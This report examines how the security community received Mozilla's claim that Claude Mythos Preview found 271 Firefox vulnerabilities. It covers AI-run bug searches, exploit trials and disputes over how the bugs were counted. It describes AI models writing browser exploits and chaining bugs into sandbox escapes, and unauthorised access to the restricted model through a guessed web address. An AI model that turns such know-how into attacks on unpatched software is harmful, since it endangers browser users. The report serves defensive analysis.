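# How the Security Community Received the Firefox Bugs Found by Claude Mythos Preview

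## What Mozilla did and what it announced

Firefox is Mozilla's free, open-source web browser, used by hundreds of millions of people. On 21 April 2026, Mozilla released version 150 and announced that the release fixed 271 security vulnerabilities its engineers had found with an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. Two weeks earlier, the AI company Anthropic, which owns the model, had decided not to release it to the general public, largely because of how well it can break into software. In the post that gave the figure, *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla concluded, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Security researchers, reporters and open-source maintainers have argued about the number and that conclusion ever since.

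### How attackers break into a browser

A browser processes scripts, images and layout instructions from every site a user visits, and a hostile site can supply these in any form it chooses. Much of the Firefox code that handles them is written in C++, some of it decades old, and C++ programmers manage memory by hand. A mistake can let the program read or write memory it shouldn't, and an attacker who controls what gets written may be able to take over the program. Mozilla has moved parts of Firefox to Rust, a language that prevents many of these mistakes, but it cannot stop all other work to rewrite the rest.

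Its engineers therefore assume that some page-handling code will fail and try to contain the damage. Firefox runs each website in a separate process inside a sandbox, which blocks access to most of what an attacker wants, such as the user's files. When a sandboxed process needs something done that requires wider rights, it sends a request to a more privileged "parent" process. An attacker who takes over the page-handling code therefore needs another bug to escape the sandbox, often one in how the parent handles those requests, and sometimes further bugs to defeat the operating system's own protections. Such a sequence is called a chain. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, one serious bug alone does not compromise the browser in most cases.

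One of the bugs in that account let a sandboxed process send the parent process an arbitrary wallpaper image, which the parent would decode. To exploit it, an attacker would also need a bug that gave them control of the sandboxed process and a flaw in an image decoder. Mozilla called the decoder flaw hypothetical but fixed the wallpaper bug anyway.

### The terms, on one invented bug

Suppose a web page displays a list, and Firefox sets aside a block of memory for each item. While Firefox is drawing the list, a script on the page deletes an item. Firefox frees that item's block, but the drawing code still has the old address and reads from it. Programmers call this bug a use-after-free, and the term appears repeatedly in Mozilla's security notices.

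A *vulnerability* is a bug with security consequences, even if nobody has ever abused it. Mozilla applies the word to any bug that an attacker could plausibly exploit, without first proving that it can be exploited.

A *test case*, or proof of concept, is an input that reliably triggers the bug. Here it might be a ten-line web page that deletes the item at the wrong instant. An engineer opens the page in a build of Firefox that includes AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects bad memory accesses and reports where they happened. If the tool reports one, the bug is real, though an attacker may not be able to do harm with it.

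An *exploit* for the invented bug would have to put chosen data into the freed block before the drawing code uses the block again, and that data would have to make the browser run the attacker's instructions. Writing an exploit takes a different skill from finding the bug, and this one would still leave the attacker inside the sandbox. Epoch AI, a research group that examined whether people had overhyped Mythos, also distinguishes a weakness from a way to use it, and says an attack needs both.

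The list bug is a *zero-day* while Mozilla is unaware of it or has no fix for it. Some writers use that term only for flaws that attackers already exploit. After the fix ships, the bug becomes an *N-day*, which is still dangerous to everyone who has not updated. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can study a fix and work backwards to the flaw. Mozilla therefore hides its reports on fixed bugs until most users have the new version, as its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) explains.

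One way to look for the list bug is *fuzzing*, which means automatically generating huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer might produce a deletion at exactly the wrong moment, or it might run for years without doing so. A skilled researcher could instead read the drawing code, notice that nothing prevents a script from deleting an item halfway through, and write the test case directly. Until recently only people could do this, and few did it well. Language models now search in much the same way. They read source code, guess what could go wrong, and run the program to check.

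A *CVE* is a public identifier for a vulnerability. For example, CVE-2026-2763 identifies a use-after-free in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the scripts on web pages. If an outsider reported the list bug, Mozilla would normally give it its own CVE. If Mozilla's staff found it, the bug might share a single CVE with a hundred others, so the number of CVEs can be much lower than the number of bugs.

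### Anthropic's search with Claude Opus 4.6

An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, searched Firefox for bugs before Mythos Preview did. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2025 researchers at Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.5 had nearly solved CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. They wanted a harder test, so they built one from old Firefox CVEs. Opus 4.6, the next model, reproduced a high percentage of them, but it might have seen some of those bugs in its training data. The team then had it search the current version of Firefox for unreported bugs, which would not have this problem, starting with the JavaScript engine.

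After twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it and filed a report with Mozilla, along with a patch the model had written. By the time they had finished, the model had produced fifty more crashing inputs. A Mozilla researcher got in touch and encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each crash, even if they were unsure it mattered for security. This left Mozilla's engineers to sort the submissions, which Anthropic never presented as all being vulnerabilities.

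The search lasted two weeks, covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of them high in severity. *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, Mozilla's post from March, gives the same 22 and 14 and adds that the model found 90 other bugs, which also makes 112 in total. The security notice for Firefox 148, which Mozilla (2026) published on 24 February, matches the vulnerability counts. It credits Anthropic's researchers "using Claude" in 22 entries, of which 14 are rated high, seven moderate and one low.

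The Opus figures hold up, but two claims Anthropic based on them need qualification. Its red team later wrote that Mozilla had confirmed all 112 as true positives. All were real bugs, but about four in five had no security consequences. Many of the lesser ones were assertion failures, in which one of the program's internal checks fails. Fuzzers find those too, though the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed. In a chart caption, Anthropic also wrote that the 22 vulnerabilities exceeded the number reported in Firefox in any single month of 2025. Mozilla's later chart shows 20 to 30 security fixes in each month of that year. The two charts presumably count different things, so whether 22 was a record depends on which chart is used.

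Ben Asher and colleagues then tested whether Opus 4.6 could write exploits for the bugs it had found. They ran several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and asked the model to prove each success by reading and writing a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice. Both exploits worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed the sandbox and some other defences. They concluded that the model was far better at finding and fixing bugs than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage, but they doubted that the gap would last very long.

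Meanwhile, Mozilla had started running Opus 4.6 itself, with its own software around the model. By mid-April it had reported dozens of vulnerabilities beyond those Anthropic had found, with fixes in the updates after Firefox 148.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The gap between finding and exploiting bugs lasted about a month after that post. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that its staff had been using since 24 February. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to attack software, and attributes its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

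They also repeated the Firefox experiment. Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and got partial control of the program in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, explains that the model received crashes Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and had five tries starting from each category. The sandbox was again missing. Almost every success used the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. The increase from two to 181 therefore measures how reliably the model can turn a promising bug into working code. It does not mean that Mythos Preview had 181 different ways into Firefox, or even one way into a complete, up-to-date copy.

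Carlini and colleagues also describe a case in which the model chained four vulnerabilities into a web browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which calls the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving fast.

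Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access for defensive work. It reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models and that defenders should use the time before then. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Mozilla is not one of the eleven partners. It describes its access to an early version of the model as part of the collaboration that began with Opus 4.6.

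Anthropic loosened the restriction in stages. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so. A week later, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, and gave Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. The Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their use in risky areas such as cybersecurity. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a broader scheme with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. The newest version in late 2026 is Mythos 5.2, several releases after the model that found the 271 bugs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is still open only to vetted organisations.

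### Mozilla's two posts

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote the announcement of 21 April, as TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported the next day. The short post mostly argues that bugs in a program like Firefox are finite, and that attackers lose their old advantage of needing only one when bugs become cheap to find. Holley wrote that in 2025 a single such bug in a well-defended program would have been a red alert, and described the "vertigo" of seeing so many at once.

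Outsiders could check little in the post, which did not list the bugs or their severity. Mozilla (2026) published about forty CVEs in the security notice for Firefox 150 and credited Claude in only three. The notice did not contain 271 entries because Mozilla had grouped its internal finds under a few shared identifiers.

Mozilla published a fuller account on 7 May, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) linked to it in a post of that date, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Three Mozilla engineers, Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler and Frederik Braun, explained how they had counted and rated the 271 bugs and described the software they had built around the model. They also made twelve bug reports public. Mozilla usually keeps such reports private for several months, but the engineers called the early release a calculated decision, given the interest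 in the subject. The twelve include a 15-year-old bug in the HTML element that captions a group of form fields and a 20-year-old bug in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. The engineers said their selection was "somewhat arbitrary", and the twelve show the model's more impressive finds, so they are a poor guide to the typical bug among the 271. More than 100 people had contributed code to the effort.

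By early summer four positions had formed. Holley argues that defenders can now win because they can find the bugs in their own software before anyone else does. Others hold that Anthropic and Mozilla oversold the result. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. A third group expects attackers to gain first, because they can use the same abilities against software that has not yet been patched. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that this could happen in the short term. A fourth group says the real limit is fixing bugs, and that finding them was never the hard part for the people who must repair them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to open-source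 maintainers and only 97 fixed. Anthropic had conceded the point in its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which identified checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck.

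## What the 271 counts and how the press reported it

Mozilla announced the figure of 271 on 21 April and explained it on 7 May. In between, reporters and critics tried to reconcile Holley's post with the security notice for Firefox 150, and some drew conclusions that Mozilla's later figures contradict.

### The first reports

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* has a careful headline, which adds that Mozilla "believes it shifts security toward defenders", but the article itself is looser. Holley had written that "so far" Mozilla had found no category of bug that humans can find and the model can't. Help Net Security dropped the "so far" and wrote that such models had "proven to be as capable" as the best researchers. It also reported him as adding that bringing exploits to zero was unrealistic, which sounds like a limit on his optimism. In Mozilla's post, that remark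 describes the old situation, which he thought was ending. The article closes with the danger of misuse and a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* adds that the intruders guessed the model's web address through a vendor's systems, and ends with the question of whether the model's abilities will leak faster than patches ship. Wired interviewed Holley about the transition, which he expected to be hard. Even the friendlier coverage included some worry along with the claim that defenders could win.

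SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* checked the announcement against the security notice. The notice listed more than 40 CVEs, only three of them credited to Claude. The article concluded that many of the 271 were "likely lower-severity issues" or too minor to get a public CVE, and suggested that they might be extra hardening or bugs in code that no attacker could exploit.

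### The three entries that name Claude

A blog post called *You're smarter than this* did the same count more thoroughly and more angrily. Its writer found nine high-impact entries, 18 moderate and 11 low, plus three high-impact ones that covered both Firefox and Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program. That made 41, and the writer told Holley he was 230 short. The writer speculated that Mozilla might have counted the same bug several times or used a counting method it hadn't explained.

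The last guess was right. The Mythos bugs went into the three entries shared with Thunderbird, which are rollups, the shared CVEs Mozilla uses for bugs it finds internally. Mozilla credited these entries to named employees and the fuzzing team, without mentioning Claude. The blog post's tally for them was "zero from Mythos". (The notice now has 43 entries. Mozilla appears to have added two later, both from its own fuzzing team.)

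The three entries that do name Claude are not among the 271. According to Mozilla, Anthropic's red team had reported those bugs a couple of months earlier, and each got its own CVE.

The number of credits depends mostly on who filed the bugs, so it also doesn't support the blog post's argument that Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos by number of vulnerabilities fixed. Claude has 22 credits in the notice for Firefox 148 and three in this one, but Anthropic ran the February search and filed its bugs from outside, while Mozilla's own staff ran Mythos. CVE counts are even less reliable for comparing browsers, because some browser makers assign no CVEs to bugs their own staff find.

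SecurityWeek's inference failed for the same reason. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs, or two thirds, sec-high. Some evidence of this was available in April, when all three rollups were rated "high" and carried a warning that attackers could have exploited some of the bugs with enough effort. But a rollup has a single rating for all its bugs, so outsiders could not have worked out until May that 91 of the 271 were moderate or low.

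In April, The Next Web correctly explained that the rollups accounted for the gap between 41 and 271. But it named use-after-frees in the DOM (the browser's internal model of a page) and in WebRTC (which handles video calls) as the most dangerous flaws. Those descriptions match two individually numbered entries in the notice. One came from Anthropic's earlier batch and the other from an outside researcher, Nan Wang, so neither seems to belong to the 271. The Next Web also reported that Mythos found more than twelve times as many vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6. The arithmetic is right (271 against 22), but it compares two weeks of work by a small outside team with a much larger effort inside Mozilla.

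### What the severity ratings measure

Mozilla sorts vulnerabilities into four grades. Among the 271 there were 180 sec-high, 80 sec-moderate, 11 sec-low and no sec-critical.

Under the short definitions Mozilla gave in May, a sec-high bug is one that normal behaviour, such as browsing to a page, can trigger. A sec-moderate bug would be sec-high except that the victim has to do something unusual and complex. A sec-low bug is annoying but far from causing harm. The full rules, on a public wiki, give a better idea of what grade a bug found by Mythos would get. Memory-safety bugs are sec-high by default. They drop to moderate if they occur only when the computer runs out of memory and nobody can show how to bring that about precisely. Bugs that depend on unreliable timing and crash the browser also drop to moderate, unless the attacker can keep trying. A bug that only crashes the process displaying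 a page and can't be exploited does not count as a security bug and gets no severity grade.

Mozilla rates most of these bugs by their symptoms. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds memory access, the engineers assume that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort. They generally don't try to exploit it themselves, because an engineer who failed might wrongly dismiss a dangerous bug, and the attempt would take time away from finding and fixing others.

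The short definition is a little misleading for sandbox escapes. The wiki lists them as sec-high, though visiting a web page is not enough to trigger one. Several of the twelve reports Mozilla published describe sandbox escapes. To find them, Mozilla let the model alter Firefox's source code, provided the altered code ran only inside the sandboxed process, to simulate an attacker who had already broken into it. Mozilla's bug bounty programme has similar rules. The 180 bugs should therefore not be read as 180 separate ways for a web page to attack Firefox.

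### Three rollups and 423 fixes

The three rollups in Firefox 150 contain 154, 55 and 107 bugs, for a total of 316. That is 45 more than the 271 Mozilla said it had found with Mythos Preview. The total is higher because rollups include bugs found internally by any method, and Mozilla's security team also looks for bugs by fuzzing, reading code and running other models.

The rollups differ in which versions of Firefox they affect. Mozilla maintains editions for organisations that don't want new features every month. The 55 bugs were present in the edition based on Firefox 115, which dates from 2023, and in all later versions. The 107 were in the edition based on Firefox 140, from mid-2025, but Mozilla did not list them for the older one. It listed the remaining 154 only for the current version, probably because most of that code was newer or had changed. So about half of the 316 had almost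 certainly been in Firefox for at least ten months. Mozilla has not split the 271 in the same way.

Firefox 150 was also only one of April's releases. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, and its May post accounts for all of them. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 382 itself. Those 382 were the 271 plus another 111 that Mozilla said were split "roughly in third" between three sources, or about 37 each.

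| Where April's fixes came from | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

On these figures, Mythos Preview accounts for roughly 308 of the 423 fixes, or nearly three quarters. Without the AI pipeline, about 78 fixes would be left, still far more than Mozilla's 2025 average of between 21 and 22 a month from all sources. The 41 outside reports alone are nearly twice that average. Mozilla said that such reports had risen significantly in the last few months but did not say how many of the people sending them had used AI.

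### Whether they were zero-days

Schneier (2026) used the disputed term "zero-days" in his headline, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. A reader named Dave objected below the post that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities, "most of which were not zero-days". Ars Technica's April report appears under two headlines, one with "zero-day vulnerabilities" and the other with "security vulnerabilities". Mozilla had done much to encourage the stronger term, because Holley's post uses it in both the title and the web address, though the text refers only to vulnerabilities.

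Whether Schneier's headline was wrong depends on which of the two meanings of "zero-day" one uses. In the broad sense, all 271 bugs were zero-days when Mythos found them. They stopped being zero-days when Firefox 150 shipped, the day most people first heard of them.

If the word means a flaw that attackers are already using, there is no sign that any of the 271 qualified. Mozilla reserves sec-critical for bugs that are public, that attackers are known to exploit or that are exceptionally easy to exploit. None of the 271 got that rating, though Mozilla can only go by the attacks it knows of. The label was in use at the time, since Mozilla (2026) rated a rollup in Firefox 150.0.1 critical a week later.

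"Vulnerabilities" was a better word for headlines than "zero-days", which many readers take to mean an emergency. One commenter on Schneier's blog, perhaps joking, wanted the programmers responsible fired and blacklisted on suspicion of sabotage. Other commenters linked to a critique by the security researcher Davi Ottenheimer, who thought the claims about Mythos were largely marketing. On 5 May, two days before Mozilla's explanation, a reader was still pointing out that the notice marked only three bugs as found with Claude.

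### Whether a crash is a vulnerability

Mozilla's May post settled how the numbers added up, and people then argued about the word "vulnerability". Much of this argument took place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread HieronymusBosch started, titled *Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Several people who worked on Firefox replied there under their usernames.

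A user called jerrythegerbil objected that a bug becomes a vulnerability only when somebody has verified, "with a proof of concept or other substantial evidence", that it has security implications, and that until then it is a bug, or at most a potential vulnerability. The user thought it was impressive enough that Mythos had found 271 valid bugs, and that Mozilla should have claimed no more than that.

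IainIreland, a Mozilla engineer who had fixed some of the bugs, conceded a good part of this. "So were all 271 bugs exploitable? Absolutely not," he wrote. He explained that what Mozilla calls a vulnerability is roughly what the critic called a potential vulnerability. Once the engineers know a bug might be exploitable, investigating further is usually not worth the effort, so they assume the worst and fix it.

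Another of the engineers, mozdeco, disputed the facts, saying that Mythos had written a proof of concept for every bug that crashed with unsafe memory behaviour. Mozilla's pipeline looks only for crashes, so every bug it found had a proof of concept. People had found a smaller number by manual auditing, without a proof of concept, but "easily more than 90%" of all the bugs under discussion had one.

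The two sides meant partly different things by "proof of concept". For mozdeco it meant a test case that makes Firefox misuse memory. The critic seems to have wanted a demonstration that an attacker would gain something, which another commenter suggested calling an "exploit". Nearly all of the 271 pass the critic's test under mozdeco's meaning, but most presumably fail under the stricter one, since Mozilla doesn't usually write exploits.

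Another user, ZrArm, also complained about the security notice's sentence "some of these bugs showed evidence of memory corruption", taking it to imply that most of them showed none. mozdeco replied that Mozilla had used this stock sentence for years, and that almost all the Mythos bugs did show such evidence. All three rollups contain the sentence word for word. Mozilla later broadened it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-84144* (2026) reproduces a rollup of 1 September, from before Mozilla stopped issuing rollups, which is labelled "Internally found bugs" and also allows for "another security-relevant defect".

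ZrArm also asked why Mozilla didn't have Mythos check which bugs are exploitable, since it is supposed to be good at writing exploits. In reply, mozdeco said Mozilla would rather scan more code than write exploits. That is a sensible policy for a browser maker, but it means nobody knows how many of the 271 bugs an attacker could have used. The share could be small, since almost every success in Anthropic's exploit trial relied on the same two bugs. However, the model may simply have used the easiest ones, and it started from crashes that an older model had found.

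The best argument for Mozilla is that it counted consistently. IainIreland wrote that the 271 were security bugs by the standards Mozilla had applied for years, and that if the number was inflated, "we've also been consistently inflating the baseline". If only one in ten of the bugs Mozilla calls vulnerabilities were exploitable, both counts would shrink by the same proportion. Firefox 150 would have fixed about 27 exploitable bugs found by Mythos, compared with about 26 from all sources in the whole of 2025.

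The documents support him on the standard. In an undated message to its developers, apparently from well before Mythos, Mozilla had already announced that sec-critical and sec-high would no longer differ in the technical type of bug. It repeated this rule in May. There is also some evidence that Mozilla didn't inflate the count. *You're smarter than this* had objected that "security-sensitive bugs", Holley's phrase for the 22 found by Opus 4.6, are different from "vulnerabilities", his word for the 271. Mozilla's wiki does distinguish the two, with a separate label, sec-other, for bugs that are sensitive without being vulnerabilities. But the 22 all had CVEs and severity ratings, so Holley was using the terms imprecisely, and both numbers count the same kind of bug. IainIreland mentioned that Mozilla had kept some harmless bugs hidden only because Mythos was still a secret. Those would have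 received the sec-other label, and the 271 excludes them.

Even if the standard stayed constant, however, the mix of bugs that met it may have changed. If the model's bugs were less exploitable on average than the ones Mozilla used to fix, the improvement would be smaller than the count suggests. One engineer's impressions point the other way, at least for the JavaScript engine. IainIreland, who worked on part of the code, said the most impressive finds there were cases in which Firefox checks something and acts on it later, and the test case cleverly makes the check out of date in between. He thought the AI's bugs were closer to what a human researcher finds by reading code, whereas fuzzers tend to stumble on odd coincidences. Nobody has published a measurement.

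Another engineer, mccr8, said the finds lean towards memory corruption because those bugs pass the pipeline's automatic check most easily. Mozilla's sec-high list also includes bugs that can let an attacker fake the address bar or steal a user's files without crashing anything. A search built around crashes would mostly miss these bugs, so the count of 271 is weak evidence of how many of them Firefox has.

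The May post changed some minds. A user called kajman had dismissed the April announcement as "shameless product boosterism for Anthropic". After reading the fuller account, kajman found it hard to deny that there was something real in it, but still thought Mozilla defined a vulnerability more broadly than many people would expect.

### April compared with 2025

Mozilla's May post included a chart of the security bugs it had fixed in Firefox each month, from all sources and at all severities. The figures are these:

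| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | 20 | 26 | 31 | 17 | 21 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 26 | 19 | 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | 61 | 76 | 423 | | | | | | | | |

The monthly totals for 2025 add up to 258 bugs, fewer than the 271 from Mythos in a single release. April's total of 423 is nearly twenty times the 2025 monthly average. The rise had begun before Mythos bugs reached users in large numbers. February and March were already at about three times the 2025 level, while Anthropic and then Mozilla were searching with Opus 4.6.

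The jump from March to April looks somewhat steeper than the underlying change because Mozilla counted each bug in the month its fix shipped. Its engineers had been searching with AI models since February, and a large share of the resulting fixes shipped together in Firefox 150. Fixes averaged about 187 a month over February, March and April, still almost nine times the monthly average for 2025.

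The numbers have stayed high since. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Firefox 159 shipped in late October with 167 security patches. If those patches are counted the same way as the bugs in the chart, that release fixed more bugs than Mozilla fixed in the first seven months of 2025.

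## The case that defenders can now win

Holley's April post is mostly an argument, based mainly on what Mozilla's engineers saw while using the model. Previously, he wrote, Mozilla and other makers of critical software had "largely fought security to a draw" and quietly accepted that they would never eliminate exploits. Instead, they tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford one, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste it on a casual target.

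The draw was on unequal terms because a defender has to protect all of a very large program, while an attacker needs only one way in. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) starts from the same imbalance and predicts that AI will widen it by helping attackers search for a way in, though it also describes opportunities for defenders. Holley expects AI to remove the imbalance because of the kinds of bugs machines can find.

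### Bugs that only people could find

Fuzzers had long been Mozilla's main automated way of finding bugs, but they cover some parts of Firefox much better than others. One of the twelve bug reports that Mozilla published in May describes a bug they had missed for years. In an HTML table, setting rowspan=0 on a cell makes it extend to the bottom of its section. Firefox kept a row count in a field with a maximum value of 65,535. A page that used this setting and added more rows than that could bypass the limit check and overflow the field. Fuzzers presumably missed the bug because randomly generated pages rarely combine rowspan=0 with such a large table. Someone reading the code could notice the limit and ask what happens beyond it.

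Holley argues that attackers had the advantage when only skilled people could search this way, because an attacker could spend months of expensive human effort to find a single bug. Mozilla could hire skilled people too, but it needed to find all such bugs, and there were never enough skilled people to do that.

The idea is older than Mythos. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model of the zero-day market built by James Houghton of MIT, Collin Greene of Facebook and Ryan Ellis of Harvard. In their model, better tools for finding bugs were worth much more to defenders than to attackers. Katie Moussouris, who presented the work, said the best attackers didn't use tools because "they're that good". Defenders with good tools would more often find bugs that attackers had stockpiled, and fixing them would make the stockpile worthless.

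Holley thinks Mythos Preview is such a tool. Mozilla has spent years studying the work of the world's best security researchers, and he judged the model "every bit as capable". It had so far missed no category of bug that people can find, however complex.

That judgement comes from people who know the code well, but it is about kinds of bug. A model could find examples of every kind and still miss most of the individual bugs. Holley's argument depends on the share of bugs the model finds, and he gave no estimate of it.

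### An example with two bugs

An attacker usually needs a chain of bugs to take over Firefox. A small example with invented numbers shows how much the defender gains by finding more of them.

Suppose Firefox contains 20 bugs that let a web page take over the sandboxed process and 10 that let an attacker escape from the sandbox. A skilled person could find any of them, and an attacker needs one of each kind. A casual attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given bug, while a patient one who can spend months searching has a 50% chance.

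The casual attacker has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one page bug and a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one escape. Multiplying the two gives a 57% chance of a complete chain. The patient attacker is almost certain to succeed. Suppose the defender removes the same share of each kind of bug before either attacker starts looking.

| Share of bugs removed | Page bugs left | Escapes left | Casual attacker succeeds | Patient attacker succeeds |
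|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 27% | 97% |
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 20% | 93% |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 7% | 70% |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 2% | 38% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Removing 90% of the bugs cuts the casual attacker's chance from 57% to 2%. If one page bug were enough for an attack, removing the same share would cut it only from 88% to 19%. The sandbox makes bug-fixing more effective because each round of fixes removes bugs from both halves of the chain.

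Suppose also that fuzzers can reach only 60% of the bugs, no matter how long they run or on how many computers. A defender who relies on them can't get past the 60% row of the table, where the patient attacker succeeds 93% of the time. A tool that can also find the other 40% lets the defender move down the table, which is why Holley emphasizes closing the gap between the bugs machines can find and the bugs people can find.

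The last column also shows why he has to conclude that defenders can find *all* the bugs. With nine in ten bugs gone, the patient attacker still succeeds more than a third of the time. Governments that buy browser exploits are patient attackers. *Core Collapse* describes an attacker's options as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that every step in a chain has to work but the attacker needs only one working chain.

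The example assumes that any page bug works with any escape, and that each search for a bug succeeds or fails independently of the others. It also assumes that developers add no new bugs and that every user gets the fixes immediately. Some real attacks need a third bug to defeat the operating system's protections, which would lower the attackers' chances.

The least realistic assumption is that attackers' chances stay fixed while the defender's tools improve, because attackers can use AI models too. But attackers with similar models would mostly find bugs the defender had already removed, so their chances could rise or fall.

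In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides invest more. They used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered vulnerabilities. In both cases, increases in investment by both sides favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have a probability p of finding any one of 100 bugs, independently of each other. The attacker can use only the bugs they find and the defender misses, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 9 bugs when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, 9 when p is 90%, and 1 when p is 99%. Making bugs easier to find therefore helps attackers until p reaches 50%, then hurts them. Holley's optimism is justified only if Firefox has passed that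 point or soon will.

One of his colleagues was less sure that defenders could win decisively. Brian Grinstead, who co-wrote Mozilla's May post, thought that having the tool "shifts the advantage a little bit to defense", according to AIChief, a news site. "Realistically, nobody knows the answer to this yet," he added.

### Whether the bugs are finite

Holley argues that Mozilla can realistically work through all of Firefox's bugs. This is a stronger claim than that the number of bugs is finite, which is true of any program. He gives two reasons.

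Mozilla had seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Holley disagrees with some commentators who expect future models to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability that people cannot understand. Such discoveries would open a new gap that whoever had the strongest model could exploit.

Jack Cable, a former adviser at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now runs Corridor, a company that sells security for AI coding. He made a similar observation in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026), where he said that nearly all the vulnerabilities frontier models find belong to familiar classes, even when nobody knew about the particular bug. Still, a bug usually looks more ordinary after someone has explained it. The table bug is easy to follow for anyone who knows about the 65,535 limit, yet people overlooked it for years. Mozilla's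 engineers had already seen the model's test cases when they judged what a human could have found, which probably made the bugs look easier than they were.

Holley's second reason is that Firefox is divided into modules so that developers can reason about whether each part is correct. He calls it "complex, but not arbitrarily complex". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the point more simply at an event in May: "There are only so many bugs to find." Neither statement indicates how many there are. Mozilla's engineers said in May that they had not found them all, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported another batch in November.

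Holley raised the most serious objection to this part of the argument himself, in a footnote. He warned that as AI does more of the programming, code could outgrow human understanding, and bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. He called it essential to keep critical software comprehensible to people. Velasco, in *Firefox Maker Mozilla Says AI Could End the Era of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, for the technology site HotHardware, treated this as a caveat to an optimistic announcement. A reader of Schneier's blog concluded more bluntly that "vibe coding", in which people let AI write programs they barely inspect, favours attackers.

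The footnote matters because it means developers keep adding bugs, so the supply isn't fixed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they add 10 bugs a month and that a monthly search removes half of all the bugs present. The number left after each search settles at 10. If AI doubles the amount of new code, and the bugs double with it, the number settles at 20. If the new code is also so hard to follow that each search finds only a quarter of the bugs, it settles at 60. The defender still fixes 20 bugs a month in that last case, so the number of fixes alone would not show how many bugs remain and could be mistaken for success.

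Better code from AI would not necessarily solve this. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of a congressional hearing in June, an AI company's chief executive (possibly Cable, who testified that month) said that AI could write safer code line by line and still add more vulnerabilities overall, because it writes so much more code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a similar forecast by the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expected AI to leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones. Lohn also thought AI might help defenders design less vulnerable systems.

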